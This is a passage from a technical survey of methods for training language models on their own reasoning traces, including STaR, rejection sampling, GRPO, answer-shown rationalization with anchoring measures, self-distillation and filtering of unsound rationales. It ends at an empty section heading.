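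Changing a hard problem seems to work better than spending more effort on the original. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote hard problems in simpler forms so that the model could earn some reward on them. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. STaR dealt with hard problems by putting the answer in the prompt.

### Drift in style

Checking the final answer doesn't constrain how the rationale is written. Each round's training text comes from the previous round's model, so an odd pattern that doesn't reduce accuracy can persist and grow. Keeping the exemplars in the prompt limits this drift, but Zelikman and colleagues did not see drift as entirely bad. Leaving the exemplars out shortens the prompt, which speeds up generation, and makes the model less bound by the quality and difficulty of the first few rationales. The researchers advise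 keeping the exemplars when the style needs to be consistent.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a later model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rationales drifted far. The company DeepSeek trained it from a base model by rewarding correct answers and the right format. Its rationales became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The rationales became more readable, but accuracy fell slightly.

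### One sample or many

A developer can also sample many rationales for each question and keep any that reach the correct answer, which is known as rejection sampling. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For example, 32 attempts at q = 2% give a 48% chance of at least one correct answer.

The attempts have to differ, so the temperature must be above zero. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%.

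Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 as an alternative to hints, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those from STaR without hints. Sampling made faulty reasoning much more likely to end in a right answer. In the addition task, the written steps became meaningless over successive rounds and the model stopped improving. A year later, Singh and colleagues got good results with a temperature of 0.7.

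| | STaR | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model | PaLM 2 models, described as pretrained |
| Tasks | Everyday knowledge, addition, school math | Competition math (MATH), programming (APPS) |
| Samples per question | 1, greedy | 32 for math, 64 for programming |
| Most rationales kept per question | 1 | 10 |
| Hints for failed questions | Yes, in the full version | No |

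The tasks explain part of the difference. A muddled rationale has a one-in-five chance of reaching the right answer in CommonsenseQA, but it will rarely solve a competition problem or pass a set of program tests. Lucky guesses can't explain the whole difference, since they are also rare in addition, where the damage was clearest. GPT-J's weakness probably mattered more. Randomness helps a strong model find alternative solutions but mostly causes a weak one to make more mistakes. Neither paper tested these explanations separately.

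ReST-EM raised the scores of two PaLM 2 models on MATH by about 6 points each, slightly more for the larger model. Running several rounds worked better than collecting more samples in one round. With the larger model, two rounds reached 41.0% and three reached 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. These gaps are small, and Singh and colleagues did not repeat the runs. On the programming problems, accuracy fell on new problems after the first round but kept rising on the training problems. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the programming set had only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH.

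Drawing many samples creates an imbalance because easy questions produce far more correct rationales than hard ones. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 samples for each of 100 counting problems from Qwen3-4B-Base and kept every correct one. The hard problems, about a third of the total, supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples. ReST-EM reduces this imbalance by keeping at most ten rationales per question. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer weather questions, keeps at most two, favoring those with fewer errors and shorter responses. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) leaves out most questions that the model always gets right.

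### From the loop to GRPO

From 2025, developers increasingly made this loop part of reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of models that play chess, describes STaR-style bootstrapping with policy-gradient updates as the main method behind recent reasoning models. The model now generates new rationales after every small update instead of once per round, and training now penalizes the reasoning in wrong rationales.

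The best-known algorithm of this kind is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. It draws a group of outputs for each question and gives output i this weight:

Aᵢ = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight outputs are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct output gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, whereas STaR would give them 1 and 0. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that step.

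DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and drew 16 outputs per question at temperature 1. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The prompt had no exemplars, only a short description of an assistant that reasons before answering. Chaudhry likewise simply asked Qwen3-4B-Base to reason step by step, and 77% of its samples ended with an explicit answer line. Exemplars are therefore less necessary for getting a rationale from recent base models, though they can still control its style.

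Davis and Recht show how these methods are related. Let t be the chance that the model answers a question correctly. Each method raises some increasing function of t. Fine-tuning on every correct sample raises t itself. Averaging over a question's correct samples, so that it counts the same whether it has one or twenty, raises approximately log t. GRPO raises approximately 2 arcsin √t. The slopes of these functions show how strongly each method pushes on a question:

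| Current chance of a correct answer | Every correct sample (t) | Equal weight per question (log t) | GRPO (2 arcsin √t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The slopes assume very many samples. With only eight, a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time usually has no correct sample, so none of the methods trains the model to do better on it. Equal weighting favors hard questions most, which is a good reason to limit how many rationales each question contributes. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of the functions over t.

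Training against wrong samples can become unstable, a risk that the supervised loop avoids. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that removing wrong samples puts an upper bound on the objective, which keeps training stable. Without that bound, training can keep increasing the objective by making wrong answers ever less likely, until the model breaks down.

Experiments disagree about how much GRPO adds. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared it with RAFT, a loop that draws four samples for each of 1,024 problems, trains the current model on the correct ones and repeats. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, they averaged accuracy over three math tests:

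| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6% |
| RAFT | 52.3% |
| RAFT with corrections for slightly outdated samples | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 56.3% |

On this evidence, training on correct samples alone is nearly as good as GRPO. It learned faster at first, but the model's outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues also found that GRPO's lead over a simpler policy gradient came mainly from ignoring questions for which every sample was wrong.

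Chaudhry found a much larger gap. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 counting problems that it solved some of the time, and tested it on 300 new ones:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| One round on correct samples from the base model | 66.9% |
| Three rounds, with new samples each time | 70.1% |
| GRPO, with new samples at each of 300 steps | 77.8% |

Three rounds closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO, although running the same test on a different machine could shift a score by up to 2.3 points. Differences in setup explain much of the disagreement with Xiong and colleagues, who drew new samples at every iteration from about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry used one kind of synthetic problem and did not limit the number of samples from easy problems. A supervised loop probably needs fresh samples and many different questions to keep up with GRPO, but neither experiment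 isolates these factors.

For building a dataset of rationales, Chaudhry's more important result is that the untrained base model solved 98% of 100 test problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. The models trained with GRPO solved about 96%, so although they were far more reliable on a single attempt, they did not solve a wider range of problems. For questions like these, a developer can get a correct answer with a rationale for nearly every one by sampling the base model repeatedly, without reinforcement learning.

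### Supervised rounds in 2026

Supervised training on self-generated rationales continued alongside reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1 went through both. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek sampled from the model near the end of a reinforcement learning stage, filtered the outputs and built a set of about 800,000 examples, about three quarters of which were reasoning problems. After fine-tuning on this set, the model went through reinforcement learning again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes leading training recipes as loops of this kind, in which each stage supplies data for the next.

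*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) also uses a supervised round between two stages of reinforcement learning, for a model that handles images and physical tasks. After the first stage, the model generates long reasoning traces. Filters check the answers, the quality of the reasoning and whether repeated samples agree. The developers then train a fresh copy from the pre-training checkpoint on the filtered traces, much as STaR returned to the original GPT-J, and start the second stage from that copy. Because the traces come from a reasoning model, the new copy learns reasoning patterns that the base model did not have.

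A round of supervised fine-tuning can also come before reinforcement learning, to give it more correct samples. *Zephyrus-R1* compares supervised fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, and the two in sequence. Before fine-tuning, its 4-billion-parameter model produced usable traces in 31.7% of attempts, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model needs about 1.7 times as many attempts to build a set of the same size.

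Other supervised rounds change the form of the reasoning. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the current model rewrites its own responses without seeing the solution, then trains only on rewrites that are shorter and still correct. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) has a Qwen model solve workflow problems in its thinking mode, where it writes a long trace before answering. The checked outputs then become training targets for the same model with thinking turned off.

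The term "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" no longer always means that the model being trained generated the rationales. *Marathoner* (2026) uses it for fine-tuning on traces from Kimi K3, a stronger model, which is closer to copying a teacher.

The original loop is still in use. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) describes a security alert classifier trained with AdaSTaR, a variant that tries difficult examples first. The partly trained model writes a reasoning trace for each example, a script checks the format and the answer, and the model trains on the traces that pass. For the examples the model still gets wrong, its developers show it the answer.

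## Generating rationales with the answer shown

A model that sees only the question can supply rationales only for questions it sometimes gets right. If the prompt also contains the answer, even a weak model can often write some argument for it. Showing the answer also makes it possible to generate rationales for tasks where a script can't check the result, such as writing a proof or replying to a customer. A developer who already has a good proof or reply can ask a model for reasoning that leads to it.

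Reasoning written backwards from a known answer may prepare the student poorly, because the student will later have to reason without the answer.

### Rationalization in STaR

Zelikman and colleagues call answer-shown generation "rationalization", and they used it only for questions that GPT-J had just got wrong. For the grapes question, the second prompt had the word "CORRECT" in brackets after "grocery cart", and the exemplars marked their correct options the same way. GPT-J then wrote a rationale and an answer as usual. A script still checked the answer, because a model can answer incorrectly even with a hint, and the training example left out the hint.

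On CommonsenseQA, the hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% and the share of training questions with a usable rationale from 69.7% to 86.7%. Half of the second increase came directly from hinted rationales, and the other half came from questions that GPT-J could answer without a hint after training on the larger set. The hints raised accuracy more, from 60.9% to 69.9%, when Zelikman and colleagues left the exemplars out of fine-tuning.

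On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, a difference of about eight test questions, and the run with hints had ten more rounds of training. Hints added only 0.5% of the training questions to the set, so they had little chance to improve accuracy.

The effect was clearest in addition. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit problems rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with hints. It also learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, instead of one length after another. Addition suits this method unusually well because the rationale lists the digits of the answer one by one, so a model that can see the answer can copy them and only has to fill in the rest.

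Zelikman and colleagues suggest another reason why hinted rationales might help. The rationales that GPT-J writes unaided at a low temperature are the ones it is most confident in, so training on them changes the model less. Hinted rationales come from questions the model got wrong, and they give a stronger training signal.

### Why the rationales differ

Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by p(r | x) shows how much the answer can change a rationale's probability:

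p(r | x, y) / p(r | x) = p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

The numerator on the right can't exceed 1, so showing the answer can multiply a rationale's probability by at most 1 / p(y | x). That limit is 2 for a question the model answers correctly half the time, and 100 for one it answers correctly 1% of the time. The two distributions can therefore differ most on hard questions, where hints are most needed.

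This limit applies to an ideal generator. Answer-hidden rationales that pass the answer check also follow p(r | x, y), but the model wrote them without seeing the answer. A real generator with the answer in its prompt can produce text it would almost never write otherwise. For example, it might open with "A cart is the obvious place" and dismiss the fruit basket in half a sentence. A student trained on many such rationales may learn to commit to an answer immediately, which works badly when it doesn't know the answer.

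### Three measures of anchoring

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose three measures of how strongly a rationale depends on an answer the generator could see. They call this dependence anchoring.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's vocabulary that appears in the rationale. It ignores common function words and any word that is already in the question. Let n_y(w) and n_r(w) be the number of times word w occurs in the answer and in the rationale, and let g(w) be a weight that is larger for rarer words:

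A_lex = Σ g(w) · min(n_r(w), n_y(w)) / Σ g(w) · n_y(w)

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps to predict the rationale, token by token. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the average surprisal of the next token. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. For a rationale of T tokens:

A_traj = (1/T) Σₜ [H(next token | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − H(next token | x, y, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)]

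Suppose a rationale for the grapes question begins "Shoppers use a cart", and a model has these invented entropies just before each word:

| Next word | Answer hidden | Answer shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 3.0 bits | 2.8 bits | 0.2 |
| use | 2.0 bits | 1.6 bits | 0.4 |
| a | 1.2 bits | 1.0 bits | 0.2 |
| cart | 3.2 bits | 0.4 bits | 2.8 |

The trajectory anchoring is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 bits, and most of it comes from "cart", which is hard to predict from the preceding text. If earlier sentences had established that a shopper needs something on wheels to hold the groceries, "cart" would be easy to predict even with the answer hidden. If the difference at that word were 0.2 bits, the average would drop to 0.25 bits. Computing this at every token is slow, so Peng and colleagues measured it at five points in each rationale.

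Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the rationale helps to predict the answer. Let s(y | x) be the average surprisal of the answer's tokens given the question, and s(y | x, r) the same with the rationale added:

A_prob = [s(y | x) − s(y | x, r)] / s(y | x), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the rationale lowers the average surprisal from 2 bits to 0.5, the score is 0.75. A good rationale should make the answer easier to predict, so the ideal score is above zero. A very high score on a long, open-ended answer suggests that the rationale contains a disguised copy of the answer.

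### Forbidding the answer or planning first

Peng and colleagues took questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, and had the large model Qwen3-Max write and refine an answer to each. A smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote rationales leading to those answers. The researchers compared four ways of asking for them:

- A plain prompt asked for detailed reasoning.
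- A second prompt added, three times over, that the reasoning must not state or hint at the solution.
- A stronger version also threatened punishment for any leak.
- The skeleton method first asked for a list of abstract steps and then for a rationale that followed it. Each step had one of eight labels, such as "plan", "infer" or "backtrack", and a short description that left out results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5".

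The generator had the answer throughout, even when it followed a skeleton. In the scores below, 0 represents rationales the same model wrote without the answer, and 50 is the middle of the four methods.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Threatened with punishment | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
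| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model not to reveal the answer slightly reduced the number of words it took from the answer, but made its choice of words depend more on the answer overall. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of one. They hypothesize that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, but leave tests of the model's internal activity to future work.

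The evidence that forbidding the answer makes anchoring worse is weak. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of their measure had also shown a rise, but it disappeared once they calibrated the measure against rationales written without the answer. The safer conclusion is that the instruction doesn't help. The skeleton lowered all three scores in both models, although trajectory anchoring fell less on Qwen3-8B, to 43.4.

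A skeleton doesn't make the rationale independent of the answer either. Peng and colleagues replaced the visible answer with a different one, regenerated the rationale and measured how much the wording changed. The score was 0.799 with skeletons and 0.812 with the plain prompt.

### What students learned from these rationales

To test the effect on students, Peng and colleagues generated rationales for 100,000 LMArena questions with Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They also tried a distilled version of the skeleton method, first fine-tuning the generator on examples of good skeletons and rationales. The table shows results for one student, Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard contains difficult user requests, and another model judges the responses. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 is a math competition.

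| Rationales used for training | ArenaHard | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain | 50.8 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 51.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Training on plain answer-shown rationales cut the AIME score by more than half, and the best method recovered only about 30% of the loss. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to rationales that are confident and never explore alternatives. But LMArena questions include little competition mathematics, and training on 100,000 examples of ordinary chat could damage this skill however the rationales were written. The experiment can't separate the two causes because it has no AIME result for a student trained on answer-hidden rationales for the same questions. The differences between the trained students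 are better evidence of the rationales' effect, since those students were trained on the same kinds of questions.

The researchers built the generator's training examples from reasoning written by Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, so some of the distilled method's gain may come from that model's reasoning rather than from lower anchoring.

The most useful comparison for a developer is between showing the answer and letting a strong model try several times. Peng and colleagues made this comparison on 16,000 questions, with Qwen3-Max-Preview as the generator and ArenaHard as the test, and repeated it with Kimi2.5.

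| Source of the rationales | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Kimi2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Answer hidden, best of three | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Answer shown, plain | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Answer shown, skeleton first | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Answer shown, distilled skeleton | 55.1 | 44.0 |

With both generators, plain rationales written with the answer shown did worse than a single attempt with the answer hidden. If a generator can already handle the questions, a developer therefore has little reason to show it the answers without also changing how it writes the rationales. No generator in these experiments was a base model, but one of the students was, and it also scored higher on ArenaHard with the distilled skeleton method than with plain rationales (37.2 against 32.4).

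### Mixing two copies of the student

The mismatch should be smaller for a rationale that the student itself would be likely to write. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, tried to get such rationales from human solutions to very hard math problems. Expert solutions are too terse to imitate directly. In one geometry example, the expert uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it.

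One remedy is to give the model the expert's solution and ask it to solve the problem as if for the first time. Reasoning models did this badly. They kept mentioning the reference solution, despite instructions not to, and corrected themselves less than usual. Mendes and colleagues therefore generated each rationale with two copies of the same model. The first copy, the student, saw only the problem, while the second also saw the expert's solution. They chose each token as follows:

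1. The student draws a token.
2. If the second copy gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, it stays.
3. Otherwise, the second copy draws the token instead.

The aim was to keep the student's natural way of reasoning and use the solution only to keep it on course. But with a threshold of 0.8, the student has less influence than this aim suggests. If the student gives "acute" a probability of 0.6 and the second copy gives it 0.9, the word appears with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If the second copy gives it only 0.7, the student's draw is always rejected and the probability is 0.7, regardless of the student's probabilities. The student can therefore only raise the probability of a token that is already very likely under the second copy.

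The resulting rationales can still contain jumps, where the model forces a calculation to reach a result it has seen in the solution. Mendes and colleagues used a special training objective to discourage them. It relies on the KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. At each token, training minimizes

KL(student ‖ copy with full solution) − 0.1 × KL(student ‖ copy with results only)

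The last copy is given the final answer and a list of intermediate results, but none of the steps between them, so it tends to jump from one result to the next. The minus sign pushes the student away from this behavior.

For one experiment, the researchers chose 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Training on the experts' own solutions made the model worse, and so did STaR's rationalization, where the hint was only the final number. On problems this hard, knowing that the answer is 204 says little about how to get there. The new method, with full solutions, gave these results:

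| Test | One attempt, untrained | One attempt, trained | 128 attempts, untrained | 128 attempts, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The columns for 128 attempts show how many problems the model solved at least once. Training increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve, but did not improve its success rate on a single attempt. The increase is still useful to a developer who will sample many rationales and filter them.

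Mixing the two copies helped Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mixing was slightly worse than showing the model the solution with a careful prompt. The Qwen3 models trained on 669 olympiad proofs, which no script can check. Afterwards, they did about as well as before with half as many tokens.

### Keeping the student's own text

On-policy self-distillation goes further, because the student writes the whole response from the question alone. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, one of several papers that introduced the method in January 2026, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the reference solution only for scoring. A copy of the model that can see the solution reads the student's response and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards them. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) writes the quantity to minimize as

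L = average over tokens t of KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

where qₜ is the next-token distribution with the solution in view and pₜ is the student's. The dataset then contains no answer-shown text, but the training targets still depend on the answer, so part of the mismatch remains.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that the more information the scoring copy had, the less the student expressed uncertainty as it reasoned. The student's responses became shorter and it improved quickly on problems like those in training, but it did worse on unfamiliar ones, where expressing doubt and changing course helps. Scores fell by up to 40% across four instruction-tuned or reasoning models. These findings support Peng and colleagues' explanation for their AIME results, though they come from a different training method.

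Later work questions whether the solution is what helps. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports no lasting gain over the starting model when the student, the scoring copy and the final test all use the same thinking mode. Gains can appear when the scoring copy has thinking mode on and the student has it off, even if the copy never sees a solution. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues in its full title that such copies were "thinking switches all along".

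According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a hint is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, and the same hint can harm a reasoning model but help an instruction-tuned one. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) replaces the full solution with a description of the problem's structure, much as Peng and colleagues replaced direct explanation with a skeleton. The effect of such hints on a base model with few-shot exemplars is still largely untested.

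### Thoughts for ordinary text

Most pretraining text has no questions or answers, but it also leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. A web page on statistics may state a formula without the steps that lead to it. A model can write the missing steps if it sees the text on both sides of the gap. This is answer-shown generation in which x is the text so far, the answer y is the next passage, and r is a thought that explains how x leads to y. The same mismatch arises because a model that continues the page later won't have seen the next passage.

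Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, first tested whether such thoughts are useful for training. They split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences and had GPT-4o-mini, an instruction-tuned model, write a thought for each. They then continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, on the pages with the thoughts inserted. They used 8 billion training tokens for every version.

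| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| The 480 million tokens, paraphrased with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens, with thoughts inserted | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than TinyLlama, so part of the gain over plain web pages comes from learning from a better model. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, and the inserted thoughts still did better than those. GSM8K accuracy fell to 20.2% when Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages instead of keeping each thought next to the passage it explains.

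They then asked whether the small model could write its own thoughts. TinyLlama can't do this at first, so they trained it on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. A random half of the examples had the thought before its passage and the rest had it after, with different markers for the two orders. The model learned both to think before writing, denoted p(r | x), and to explain a passage it has already seen, denoted q(r | x, y).

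The training loop is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for learning when part of the data is missing. In the first step, the model fills in the missing thoughts. In the second, it trains on the text with those thoughts, and the improved model starts the next round. For each passage, the model writes four candidate thoughts with the passage in view, and each gets a weight:

w = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / q(r | x, y)

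The method then samples one candidate with probability proportional to its weight. A thought gets a higher weight if the model could plausibly have generated it before seeing the passage and if it makes the passage likely. Dividing by q corrects for thoughts that the model generates too often once it has seen the passage.

The grapes question shows how this works, with "grocery cart" as the passage and invented probabilities for two candidates:

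| Thought | p(r \| x) | p(y \| x, r) | q(r \| x, y) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper about to pay needs something to hold the groceries. | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| It must be the cart, since the cart is correct. | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |

The second thought predicts the answer better, and the generator writes it twice as often as the first. But a model that hasn't seen the answer would almost never generate it, so the first thought is chosen about 99% of the time. This weighting corrects the mismatch directly, unlike an instruction not to reveal the answer. With enough candidates, the chosen thoughts would follow the ideal distribution p(r | x, y). Four candidates are far too few to guarantee that, and if all four are poor, one of them still enters the training data.

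Ruan and colleagues ran the loop on 1.92 billion tokens of mathematical text, restarting from the original TinyLlama in each round so that any gain had to come from better thoughts. MATH scores rose for three rounds, and for four when they fine-tuned each model on MATH's training problems before testing it. The models also beat one trained on the plain text with the same amount of computation. Results improved with more candidate thoughts per passage, up to eight. In a second experiment with new text in every round, thoughts from the latest model were more useful than those from earlier models.

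Few-shot accuracy on GSM8K fell over the rounds, though it stayed above that of models trained on plain text. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the model's ability to handle everyday language, which word problems require. They tested only this one small model and one kind of text.

Two papers from 2026 extend the idea. In one, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a separate model reads each chunk of pretraining text and inserts thoughts wherever they seem appropriate. The resulting text is used as mid-training data. Because the model reads the whole chunk first, a thought near the beginning can draw on sentences near the end.

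*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) cuts each document into equal pieces and inserts a thought at every cut, so a document can grow to many times its original length. Models trained on these long documents predicted new text better than models trained on paraphrases. Ruan and colleagues had not seen this improvement on mathematical web pages. The paper also raises the concern that a generator more powerful than the student may pass on its knowledge through the thoughts.

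## Filtering out bad rationales

Checking the final answer removes outputs that never reach an answer, as well as any rationale for the grapes question that ends in "fruit basket". It does not remove false positives, such as the rationale about grapes bruising. The number of false positives depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess.

### How often a guess passes

The method used to estimate GPT-J's lucky guesses works for any generator. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 30% of questions and guesses at random on the rest. With five options, it guesses correctly on another 0.7 × 1/5 = 14% of questions, so about 32% of the kept rationales are unsound. With two options, it guesses correctly on another 35%, and about 54% of the kept rationales are unsound. Zelikman and colleagues recognized that two-way questions produce many poor rationales and left the problem unsolved.

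Drawing more samples can make this worse. A model that guesses on a five-option question has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten attempts. If the developer keeps one rationale with a correct answer per question, the share of unsound rationales rises to 68%. If the developer keeps every sample with a correct answer, the share stays at 32%, because the model produces ten such samples for each question it reasons through soundly and an average of two for each question it guesses on. Limiting rationales per question stops easy questions from dominating the dataset, but it gives lucky guesses more weight.

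One remedy is to keep a question only if at least half of its ten samples are right. Pure guessing meets this threshold 3% of the time, so the rule would reduce the share of unsound rationales to about 7%. But it also removes hard questions that the model solves properly only once or twice in ten attempts. It also doesn't help when the model's guesses follow a pattern, since a model that links "grocery" with "checking out" may choose the cart all ten times.

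Answers to math problems are harder to guess, but false positives are still common. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people check 859 solutions with correct final answers, of which 304 (35%) were unsound. The solutions came from two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The unsound share was 14% on MATH and 53% on the harder OlympiadBench. It also varies with the strength of the model that generates the solutions.

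Part of the explanation may be that the model can produce some correct answers without reasoning. When Mang and colleagues made a model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. If a problem appeared in the pretraining data, a model could write a failed derivation and then give the memorized answer.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The false-positive rate was much higher when they accepted a problem as solved if any of many samples had the right answer than when they took the one sample that a separate scoring model preferred. Rejection sampling also accepts any sample with the right answer, so it probably has the same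 problem.

### What the unsound rationales look like

Zelikman and colleagues describe six kinds of bad reasoning by GPT-J on CommonsenseQA. Every example ends in the correct answer.

| Error | Question, shortened | GPT-J's reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts that the answer fits | What might someone get from learning about science? | Learning about science would increase knowledge. | Increased knowledge |
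| Assumes the answer | A singer's foot caught on a wire and he had a small what? | The answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble. | Stumble |
| Gives no reason | Where can one gain knowledge, other than from school or text? | (Only restates the question) | Meeting |
| Invents a fact about the case | A person's hand hurts after hitting a bottle. What might happen to the bottle? | The bottle is broken. | Breaking |
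| Makes an irrelevant point | A squirrel ran home. Where is the small dog likely to be barking? | Squirrels are not small dogs. | Tree |
| Follows the hint | Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. Where might he be? | The airport is a place where people can wait for flights. | Train station |

The last error appeared only in experiments that included hints during training. GPT-J had learned that the hinted option was always right, so it gave that option even when its rationale supported another.

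Errors in math can be harder to see. In one problem from Mang and colleagues, a point goes through the same three-part process six times, and the solver has to work backwards to find where the point started. The model mistook each part for a whole process, so it undid only two of the six processes. It still got the right coordinates, because applying the process twice returns every point to its original position.

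The most common error in their sample was taking a step without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. They also counted slips that did not affect the answer. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor slips of this kind, so the two papers' false-positive rates are not directly comparable.

### Majority vote

If the questions have no labels, a developer can sample many rationales and treat the most common answer as correct. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) prompted the pretrained 540-billion-parameter PaLM with the exemplars of Wei and colleagues and sampled 32 rationales per question at a temperature of 0.7. They then fine-tuned PaLM on all the rationales that reached the most common answer.

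One question asks for the cost of a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees with a 20% tip. Two of the three printed rationales reach $108. The third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96, so the vote removes that rationale.

GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with one answer per question, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a majority vote at test time as well. Part of the gain came from training on several formats, with and without exemplars and rationales. Training only on rationales with exemplars in the prompt gave 69.4% instead of 73.5%.

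The method works because wrong answers tend to be more scattered than right ones. Huang and colleagues found that the winning answer was more likely to be correct when more rationales led to it. Fewer rationales usually lead to a wrong winner, so it adds less to the training set. But a mistake that the model makes consistently will win the vote, and voting doesn't filter out bad reasoning that leads to the most common answer.

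*CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) applies a stricter filter than majority voting to questions that a model has invented. It keeps a question only if the majority answer matches the answer the model wrote when it created the question. This worked better than the vote alone.

### Small classifiers and probability scores

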